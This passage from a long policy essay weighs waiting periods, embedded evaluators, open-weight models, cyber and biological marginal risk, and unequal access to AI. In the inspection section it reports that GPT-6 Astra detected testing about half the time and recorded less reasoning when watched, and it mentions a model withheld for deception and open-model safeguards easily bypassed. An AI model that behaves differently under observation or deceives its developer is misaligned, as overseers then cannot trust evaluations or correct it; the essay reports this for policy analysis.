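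Embedded evaluators could do much of the checking that a waiting period requires. Under the arrangement Anthropic has accepted, they have access to its offices, systems and internal risk assessments, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. They can publish their findings independently, subject to some confidentiality and security limits. If staff used a model in AI research on day 20 of a 90-day wait, an evaluator with access to the logs could notice.

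WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. These first results gave the public an estimate that didn't come from the company itself. However, Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic kept much of the evidence from publication for commercial reasons, so other experts can't fully check the estimate.

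Reports on internal models could also warn governments early. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the website LessWrong, explains that three of the four triggers for a report require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control over a model. Officials would therefore learn that a secret model had escaped its test environment even if it had damaged nothing. The text published by Trahan's office also provides for licensed organisations to verify developers' work.

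Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and audits but doubts that they will be effective. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one that it treats as its real policy. The major companies already test their models and invite outsiders to test them, so a law that only requires testing might change little.

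The release of GPT-6 Astra supports his doubts. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra could detect that it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An evaluator who can only publish an opinion may have no effect on a company afraid of losing customers to a rival.

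Inspection would be more effective if evaluators could briefly pause a model's use in AI research while a regulator reviewed their evidence. The regulator should choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the companies, because an evaluator whose next contract depends on Anthropic has a reason to be lenient. A mistaken pause would delay the company's research, so a pause should end automatically after perhaps two weeks unless the regulator renews it.

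Even good inspections could make matters worse if people trust them too much. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, according to Common Dreams, that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval. This is a good reason to have a fixed wait as well as inspections, since a wait gives people time even if the evaluators have missed something.

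Employees may notice a violation before any evaluator does. If managers tell a team to use a new model on day 10 and record the work as safety research, everyone on the team knows what happened. A law could protect employees who report this, let them speak to the regulator without their employer's permission, and void any contract that restricts these rights. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with protected whistleblowers, combined with harsh penalties, might be enough to enforce some of its rules. Relying on whistleblowers works only as long as the research needs many people, so companies that automate their laboratories will need closer inspection.

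It is uncertain whether Congress will pass anything this strict. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI laws up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding American state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored companies' existing practices became law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised Amodei's essay on X but objected that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams describes that bill as an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make legislation on his five principles one of his priorities, and publicly endorsing a specific bill would make that promise easier to believe.

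### What the small firm gets

Inspection makes a company more accountable but doesn't give anyone else access to its model. If METR finds that Anthropic's internal model is safe, the payment company still can't use it to write software, and the hospital still can't use it to check its network. Both benefit if inspection prevents a disaster. Knowing the size of the gap between internal and public models might also help a competition regulator spot a company that is using a secret model to take over its customers' markets. Otherwise, inspection doesn't change the economic position of the payment company or the hospital.

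Amodei's waiting period doesn't give ordinary firms access to the model, though it might help rival AI developers catch up, which could eventually lower prices. Of the three proposals, only Patel's requires a developer to offer a strong model for sale before using it to build the next one, so it helps those firms the most.

Two other plans would help by changing how companies use their computing power. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring frontier developers to spend at least 70% of it on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research with published results, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would slow development only if automated research passed a danger threshold. They would then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making that research safer or spreading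 the benefits of existing AI.

A developer required to reserve 70% of its computing power for customers would have much less reason to ration access, and the payment company would face shorter queues and probably lower prices. But the developer could still meet the requirement by selling an older model and keeping the newest for its own products.

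## Open-weight models as a check on restricted access

A developer that keeps its newest model for its own products has an advantage only until someone else offers an equally good model. If that model has open weights, neither the developer nor a government can switch it off. In the summer of 2026, much of the American technology industry and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the US government should protect the release of open-weight models.

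### The open letter and its signatories

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the industry, had 25 signatories in Nvidia's copy from 24 July. Microsoft's copy from early August lists more than 270, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, but Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories want policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the law to treat distillation as a legitimate technique and address unlawful copying with narrower rules. They argue that a business or university can build on a downloaded model without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier.

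On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the White House then accused Chinese companies of improper distillation and hinted that it might ban American firms from using Chinese models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off such limits, a reasonable worry after what happened to Fable 5.

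Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, no matter who trained them. IBM sells consulting and software around its open Granite models, and Google uses its models to draw customers to its cloud. Startups that build on other companies' models want low prices, and Kimi K3 costs about a third as much as Fable 5.

Signing also required little of the signers, because the letter doesn't commit them to release anything. OpenAI and Google signed it and still keep the weights of their best models private. Eight of Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners also signed, so companies with privileged access to Mythos Preview were arguing for openness too. The signers' interests don't make their argument wrong, but they are a reason to check whether openness would benefit anyone else.

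### Zuckerberg's "balance of power"

In an essay on 10 August, Zuckerberg rejected the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power", as quoted in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026). He would give "superintelligence" to everyone, because people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other". He expects labs that build AI mainly for companies and governments to shift power towards those institutions.

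Zuckerberg accepts that defenders need help. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, he would give the government early access to the most powerful models, along with engineers to repair flaws, without delaying public access. This plan is roughly Glasswing without the delay in public release. But nearly all the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model, so early access without a delay would have left them open when the public got the model.

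Meta's own conduct is mixed. On the day the essay appeared, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that ICT Business describes as a distilled version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. But The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* points out that over the previous year or so, Meta had turned towards models it could keep proprietary and charge for. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", Meta's main business.

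Open-weight models can balance power only if they give both sides tools of similar strength. A voter with Muse Glimmer cannot match Meta, which has a larger model and the computers to run millions of copies. The case for open weights as a check is stronger for institutions. A regulator, newspaper or smaller developer with a nearly equal model could test a large company's claims, and a group plotting a coup would no longer be the only one with strong AI.

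Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, even though developers may fail to control their systems. If a model pursues aims that nobody intended, giving everyone a copy multiplies the problem. Zuckerberg's argument therefore addresses concerns about monopoly much better than concerns about misalignment.

### What a free alternative does to a restriction

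Suppose a developer gives its best model only to a large bank, and an equally good open model appears four months later. A payment company can now use the open model, so the bank loses its advantage. A gang that wants to lock up a hospital's records can use it too, so the restriction no longer protects the hospital. Keeping the developer's own model restricted for another year would then have little effect on anyone.

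A restriction's effect lasts until the restriction ends or open-weight models catch up, whichever comes first. In 2026, restrictions on general use, such as those on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6, usually ended before open models caught up. Open models matter more where a restriction has no end date, as with advanced hacking abilities and internal-only models.

If developers restrict every new model, a firm that relies on open ones will always be a few months behind, which is still far better than having no model at all.

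Open weights are most valuable to people whom a developer or government might exclude altogether. A foreign bank that had an open model on its own computers in June could have kept using it when Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company. According to RedMonk, Hugging Face turned to an open model during the July attack on the company, after closed models refused to help.

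### Measuring how far behind open models are

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and the open model had to come out ahead in only 5% of those calculations. When the researchers required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in scores supports the longer figure. Open models were 8 points behind, and at the index's recent pace of about 15 points a year, the frontier covers that distance in

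8/15 × 12 ≈ 6.4 months.

Even six months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and ten at each simulated network attack. To estimate the lag, AISI matched each Chinese model to closed models with similar results and counted the months between their releases. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks.

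Two newer analyses estimate how far open-weight models lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis and looks for the first day a publicly sold closed model reached the open model's score.

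| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January–May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
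| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. A single measurement of the lag can therefore look small or large depending on when the last release was.

All these figures are based on the models that companies sell. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got Fable 5. If a developer's staff had a similar lead today, an open model 93 days behind the public frontier would be about 198 days behind the model the staff were using. Open-weight models therefore limit a developer's advantage over everyone else less than they limit an approved customer's advantage over a rejected one.

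### The defenders' head start ends too

A short lag between restricted models and comparable open-weight ones helps the payment company but hurts the hospital, which needs time to prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, says that models with hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Its example, GLM-5.3, came out in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

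Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. Barry's estimate is a little more reassuring, since it would put GLM-5.3 at the level of January or February, six or seven months before August, and somewhat short of Mythos Preview. But CAISI, which has no model to sell, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Four months wasn't enough to repair the world's software. Even in November, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Repairs can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3, with about $1,000 of computing, could attack current versions of Firefox by using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

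Software makers could shorten that window by delivering fixes sooner after they publish the code. This would protect people whichever model an attacker used, without taking a tool away from anyone. It would do less for a hospital that is slow to install updates.

### Irreversible release and marginal risk

The letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Users can remove a model's safeguards, and GLM-5.3's were already weak. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

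Supporters of open models respond by asking about marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. Anthropic made much the same argument against the suspension of Fable 5.

UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with other models before its weights were due to be released (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

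On The Last Ones, the simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models on public sale had already finished it, so Kimi K3 seems to add little to the capabilities already for sale.

But the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, which a criminal can't do. A fairer baseline is a model the criminal can use, either GLM-5.2 or a closed model with its safeguards working. Kimi K3 takes an attacker six steps further on average than GLM-5.2 does. That increase is real, but much smaller than the one that releasing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have caused.

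Judging each release only against the models already available also hides a gradual increase in danger. Kimi K3 looks less risky because GLM-5.2 is already available, and Kimi K3's successor will look less risky because of Kimi K3. After five releases, an attacker can do far more than before. A regulator could also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model from a year earlier.

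The marginal-risk reply is weaker for biology. AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, so we can't use the lag of four to seven months to estimate how soon an open model could help someone design a virus. A vaccine also takes much longer to develop and produce than a software patch, which a company can send out in days, so attackers may gain more than defenders when both get the same model.

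RedMonk's analysis includes the counterargument that someone building a biological weapon faces much higher practical barriers than someone attacking software. These barriers lower the risk from today's open models, but they might not last, and a developer couldn't take back a released model if laboratory work became easier. It is therefore reasonable to require much stronger evidence of safety before anyone publishes the weights of a model with advanced biological abilities. Developers can reduce the risk during training, but according to AISI no current method guarantees safety.

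### Who can afford to run a free model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Even if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, about the combined memory of 44 laptops with 32 gigabytes each. Muse Glimmer would need about 15 gigabytes and could fit on one of those laptops. So the open model that the hospital can run on its own machines is much weaker than the one that limits the bank's advantage.

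The hospital could rent a large open model from a hosting company instead. At advertised prices, AISI estimates that a network test with 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At these prices, a small organisation could afford to use an open model occasionally without owning the hardware to run it. The hosting company could still turn the hospital away, but another could offer the same model.

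Computing power matters more when customers use a model on a large scale. If a bank can afford to run 1,000 copies at once and a payment company can afford 10, the bank gets 100 times as much work done with the same weights. Licences can also favour large firms, which have lawyers to negotiate exceptions. Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and K3, and the licence for Alibaba's largest Qwen model limits commercial use.

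Truthout criticized the summer's debate over "open" and "safe" AI for leaving corporate power unquestioned. The economics of computing support this criticism. The payment company saves money by switching from Claude to a rented open model, but part of what it still pays goes to a cloud company and, through it, to Nvidia. Open weights weaken the companies that own the best models, but the companies that own the computers stay as strong as before.

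Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, has proposed a research commons to benefit the public. To reduce dependence on large companies, a commons would need to share computing time, data and training methods as well as finished weights. A university with only the weights can adapt a model, but it has to wait for a company to build the next one.

The open letter's requests for shared datasets and more computing power for researchers serve a similar aim. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the letter and could provide some of that computing power without waiting for Congress. But if they also chose which projects got it, researchers might hesitate to criticise them, so universities or a public body should allocate it. These shared resources would help scientists first and the payment company only later, through better public models.

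### A supply that depends on China

RedMonk finds that nearly all the largest and best open models come from China. On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all businesses, but many firms rely on models they can't replace on their own.

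Beijing is reportedly considering limits on its own top models, which could leave open models further behind closed ones. Based on Raschka's figures, without Kimi K3.1 Pro and other Chinese models, the best open model on 3 December would probably have been Amazon's Ergo, and the lag behind closed models would have been 177 days instead of 93. Existing copies of the Chinese models would keep working, but they would fall further behind with each new closed model. Ergo came out only two days earlier, so a Chinese withdrawal in November would have increased the lag even more.

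The United States could reduce the supply as well. A late-November Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and that American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation. It suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That would give defenders more time but also make restricted access more valuable to those who have it.

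Distillation also makes open models less independent of closed ones than they appear. A Chinese developer can train on the answers of a model that OpenAI sells, but not on the answers of one that it keeps internal. If American companies withhold more of their best models, open models may catch up more slowly and so become a weaker check on restricted access.

### Releasing weights after a fixed delay

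As a compromise, developers could keep a frontier model's weights private at first and publish them after a fixed period, such as six months. Defenders would know how long they had to prepare, and other firms would know when their disadvantage would end. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it published the full GPT-2 nine months after announcing it.

At 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six months of progress is 7.5 points, almost the same as the 8-point gap that Epoch measured for open models. A six-month rule would therefore give the public little more than Chinese companies already do. It would mainly serve as insurance. If Beijing stopped those companies from releasing their models, the payment company would still get a fairly recent one.

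A delay in releasing a model should last long enough for hospitals and others to repair security flaws, but end by the time open models catch up, because after that it excludes honest firms while attackers already have an equivalent. In cybersecurity, no delay could meet both conditions in 2026, because most of the reported flaws were still unrepaired when GLM-5.3 came out. In biology, a delay achieves little unless somebody uses the time to improve defences, for example by screening DNA orders.

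RedMonk finds that the voluntary delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has generally grown longer, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to commercial decisions. Meta never published the weights of its Behemoth model. Moonshot, however, planned a gap of only 11 days for Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI published their test results within that gap, but publishing results doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

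A legal deadline for release could encourage companies to keep models off the market. If the deadline ran from the date a model went on sale, a company could avoid it by never selling the model. Starting from the date staff first used the model might force the release of a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because of deception. Independent evaluators would need the power to grant exceptions, and developers would have a strong incentive to request them.

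A safer rule would require developers to publish a model's weights once open models had matched it in hacking and biology, as judged by independent testers. Attackers would gain little from the release, and everyone else would get a second source of a strong model. The rule would not bring the payment company any closer to the frontier, and it would stop working if other developers stopped publishing open models.

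## Unequal use of models anyone can buy, and proposals to spread the gains

General release and open weights both remove someone's power to refuse customers, but they don't give customers the money, spare time or skill to use the model. How much inequality a restriction adds therefore depends on how equally people use unrestricted models, and in 2026 they used them very unequally.

### Who uses the models on sale

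Light use of AI is spreading quickly, but heavy use of the best models remains rare. In July, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026), so about 94% of users had the free version. Nearly half of American adults used chatbots, most often to look up information. CircleID's *Why AI Adoption May Become the Defining Digital Divide* reports that only about 3% of American households pay for an AI subscription. It also cites a March Quinnipiac University poll in which 51% of respondents said they used an AI tool, up from 37% a year earlier.

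Differences by education appear before anyone buys access to a model. In a September 2025 Pew survey cited by CircleID, 60% of American adults with postgraduate degrees had heard a lot about AI, compared with 38% of those with a high school diploma or less. Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يُسرّع وتيرة اتساع الفجوة الرقمية* reports figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that 36% of university graduates had taken part in AI-related training over the past year, twice the share among people with only secondary schooling.

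The best data on how use varies by place come from Anthropic (2026), which sampled a million conversations with Claude from 5 to 12 February. Use within the United States was becoming more even. The five states with the highest use per person accounted for 24% of the total after adjusting for population, down from 30% the previous August. But convergence had slowed, and Anthropic now expects the states to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five. The gap between countries grew slightly, with the top 20 countries' share rising from 45% to 48%.

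Income explains much of the difference between countries. Newsbomb's *Πώς χρησιμοποιούν οι Έλληνες την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Anthropic's finding that 1% more income per person goes with about 0.7% more use of Claude. The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) gives yearly income per person as about $90,000 in the United States and $2,702 in India, a ratio of 33. The rule would then predict

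33^0.7 ≈ 12

times as much use per person in the United States. The actual ratio seems to be close to that. Americans use Claude 3.62 times as much as their working-age population would suggest, while the *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025 put India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. Dividing the American figure by the older Indian one gives about 13. India is Claude's second-largest market overall, yet it ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, and four states and territories with large technology industries account for over half of that use.

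These figures cover only Claude, which is especially popular with programmers. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that ChatGPT use has grown quickly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because people can use it in ordinary language. The worldwide gap in AI use is therefore probably smaller than the gap in Claude use.

The evidence by firm size is weaker. *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) cites Microsoft's estimate that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Microsoft sells such agents, and Frazier gives no matching figure for small firms. They probably use agents less, but any estimate of the gap would be a guess.

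People also get different results from the same model. In Anthropic's February sample, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and 4 points after also adjusting for country, model and type of use. Practice may explain only part of the difference, because Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, and early users who found it unhelpful had presumably stopped using it. If practice helps, early users will keep some advantage even after everyone else gets access.

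*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an October survey of people who use AI at work. For the tasks AI suits best, 26% of American adults said it cut the time needed to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff had stronger models, but they also had more practice and jobs unusually well suited to AI, and they may favor their own product. Releasing the internal models would have removed only the difference in models.

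A general release of Mythos Preview in April would therefore have helped the payment company, which had programmers and a budget, but would have done little for a family restaurant whose owner uses a free chatbot. It might have widened the gap between the restaurant and the payment company while narrowing the gap between the payment company and the bank.

### What a month of serious use costs

Suppose an agent reads a small company's code, rewrites part of it and tests the result. Assume the job takes 2 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens. Real jobs vary enormously, and these counts are only for illustration. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the job costs

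2 × $4 + 0.5 × $20 = $18.

The strongest models cost more than that. The table uses 2026 list prices to compare the cost of 20 such jobs a month with average monthly income per person, about $7,500 in the United States and $225 in India.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One job | 20 jobs a month | Share of US monthly income | Share of Indian monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
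| Mythos Preview, partners' price after credits | $25 / $125 | $112.50 | $2,250 | 30% | 1,000% |
| GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $45 | $900 | 12% | 400% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $25 | $500 | 7% | 222% |
| Illustrative cheaper model | $4 / $20 | $18 | $360 | 5% | 160% |
| Kimi K3, at a third of Fable 5's price | about $3.30 / $17 | $15 | $300 | 4% | 133% |

A few very rich people pull these average incomes up, so the jobs would be even less affordable for the typical person in either country. But developers often charge less for text that a model has already processed, and companies rather than individuals usually pay for work of this kind.

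A company can judge whether AI is worth buying by comparing its price with the cost of labour. Over a 160-hour month, these incomes come to roughly $47 an hour in one country and $1.40 in the other. At those rates, a $45 AI job pays for itself if it saves an hour of work in the first country, but it has to save 32 hours in the second. Many Indian programmers earn far more than the national average, which helps explain why they dominate Claude's use there. Most other Indian businesses have little reason to buy the same service at the same price.

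Falling prices will help, at least with tasks that stay the same size. Less than three months after Mythos Preview, Sol matched its performance on OpenAI's exploit test at about a twelfth of the cost. A similar fall would cut the $900 bill to $75, a third of India's average monthly income.

But jobs don't stay the same size. If the price per token halves while agents take on work that needs three times as many tokens, the $45 job rises to $67.50, and whoever can pay gets a better result than before. In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Wheeler warns that cheaper AI will not close the gap in access by itself. He is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, and internet access followed a similar pattern, in that people who could get online still had very different connections.

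People also use a model differently when they have to keep track of how much they use it. Caribou's *Is compute the new airtime* suggests that the next digital divide may run between people whose use somebody subsidises and people who have to economise. The restaurant owner on a limited free plan asks one question and accepts the answer, while the bank's analyst has the model check its answer five times.

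### When everyone has an agent and some people have thousands

Frazier calls the danger a "tokenocracy", a society where whoever can spend the most on AI gets better results in court, better chances in life and more say in government. His example is Maria, an imaginary taqueria owner in Laredo, Texas, who has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. Her landlord's lawyer drafts an eviction notice with AI, her insurer uses AI to deny her claim, and a larger competitor uses it to undercut her prices.

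Sharp and colleagues define agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number. Maria's access depends on whether an agent is offered to her and whether she can afford and operate it. Quality includes how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, how it tends to behave, and which outside systems it can use. An agent that can file a court document is more useful to her than one that reasons equally well but can only explain how to file it.

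Quantity can partly make up for quality. Suppose one strong agent solves a problem 60% of the time, while a weaker one solves it 30% of the time. If five of the weaker agents fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

The buyer still has to recognise which answer is right. If the five are copies that all make the same mistake, their combined chance stays at 30%. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that returns fall sharply when agents are very similar, and that varied groups do better. A company that can afford to run many copies therefore has an advantage over one that runs a few, but a hundred times as many agents won't usually give results a hundred times as good.

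The number of agents matters most when people compete directly. If Maria uses an agent to fill in a tax form, her landlord's better agent doesn't hurt her. In an eviction case it can, because his agent can try to answer any argument hers finds. Giving everyone a basic agent would therefore help much more with tax forms than with evictions. It could still help tenants a good deal, since many now have no lawyer and the first competent reply may help them more than the tenth.

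Frazier also uses "tokenocracy" in a second sense. In *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), he says that only people with tokens and chips can do the research needed to hold AI companies accountable. A university that can't afford to run a model ten thousand times can't check a developer's claim about how often the model misbehaves. This political inequality exists for generally available models as well as restricted ones.

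### Whether AI narrows the gap between workers

Several studies have found that AI helps weaker workers most. Sharp and colleagues cite one by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), who followed more than 5,000 customer support workers and found the largest gains among the least experienced. The AI tool suggested replies like those of skilled colleagues, so newcomers could work more like experienced staff. Experiments with writers and programmers have had similar results.

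Those workers used AI as an assistant. An agent that handles the customer from start to finish replaces the newcomer rather than making them more productive, so Sharp and colleagues doubt that the levelling effect will survive the move to agents. They also note that hiring for junior positions has fallen in industries exposed to AI, while employment of senior staff has held steady or grown.

The best-known evidence of harm to young workers comes from Stanford. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. Companies can produce this gap without laying anyone off, by not replacing the young people who leave.

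The same update's title begins with *No Widespread Displacement*, and economy-wide work by Gimbel and colleagues (2025), which Sharp and colleagues cite, found relative stability. The two results are compatible, since young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. The cause is less certain, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates also discouraged hiring. A gap that keeps growing after those shocks fade would be better evidence that AI is responsible. The 19% is reason for serious concern about one group, but it does not yet prove a general loss of jobs.

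AI agents could widen or narrow the gap between large and small firms. Large companies have more data with which to improve their agents, and better agents attract more customers, who supply more data. But a cheap agent could let two people run a business that used to need ten. Otis and colleagues tested AI advice on small businesses in Kenya and found that owners who were already doing well gained from it, while those who were struggling did worse. Access to the same advice widened the gap between these businesses, presumably because the stronger owners were better at telling which advice to follow.

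### Whether slower release protects jobs

If a strong model lets companies replace workers, withholding it could delay layoffs. The restriction would then reduce inequality between workers and company owners while increasing inequality between companies. People who want faster release give this possibility too little attention.

The speed of change matters because displaced workers need time to find other work. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030. If AI raises growth to at most about twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than anything in economic history, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. Business Today's *Rapid AI growth threatens to unemployment spike beyond historic recession levels* adds that in the more extreme scenarios, slow retraining could push unemployment above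 the level of a typical recession. The model's results depend on assumptions that Anthropic chose.

Delay may or may not help, depending on how quickly companies then adopt the model. Suppose a new model eventually eliminates 1.2 million jobs, and 50,000 displaced workers a month can find new ones. If companies adopt the model evenly over 24 months, they cut 50,000 jobs a month and no queue of workers waiting for jobs forms. If they adopt it evenly over six months, they cut 200,000 a month, the queue reaches 900,000, and it takes another 18 months to clear.

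If the developer instead withholds the model for a year and then releases it to companies that are eager to catch up, and they all adopt it within six months, the queue reaches the same 900,000 a year later. The delay helps only if someone uses the year to prepare. If the country used it to double the number of workers it could place each month, the queue would peak at 600,000 and disappear six months after the peak.

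A long delay could even make the adjustment harder. Developers keep improving the model while they withhold it, so the public gets several generations of progress at once, and more jobs may be lost in the same six months. Companies that could have learned on weaker versions have no experience with the technology when it is released. Gradual release gives workers and schools some warning about which skills are losing value.

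The restrictions of 2026 were probably too short to raise or lower inequality much. Nine weeks without Mythos-level models, or 13 days without GPT-5.6, is less time than most companies take to reorganise a department, and they could still buy older models throughout. The gap that the Stanford economists measured appeared while strong models were on general release. Pauses without an end date, such as Anthropic's in November, could have a larger effect if they last.

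Withholding a model also fails to protect jobs if the developer uses it to sell the same work. Suppose a developer keeps its best model internal and offers the payment company an automated call centre that runs on it. The call centre's staff lose their jobs, as they would have after a release, and the developer keeps more of the profit because nobody else can build a competing service.

Evidence about unrest is even thinner. Axios cites Pew findings that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 16% expect it to benefit society over the next 20 years. Some communities are obstructing new data centres. People are uneasy, but the polls don't show whether a slower release would calm them or make them resent a technology that only a few companies could use. Workers in the Sacher survey who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, so visible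 automation at work may worry people more than news about which models are available to buy.

The sensible policy is to release models gradually and prepare for job losses. A developer could warn the Labor Department some months before it releases a model that can do a common job much more cheaply, and the department could expand retraining and unemployment support in the places with most of those jobs. Little preparation is happening now. In June, AI companies helped pool $500 million for RAISE US, a retraining initiative, which comes to about $417 for each displaced worker in the example above.

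### Access to AI as a civil right

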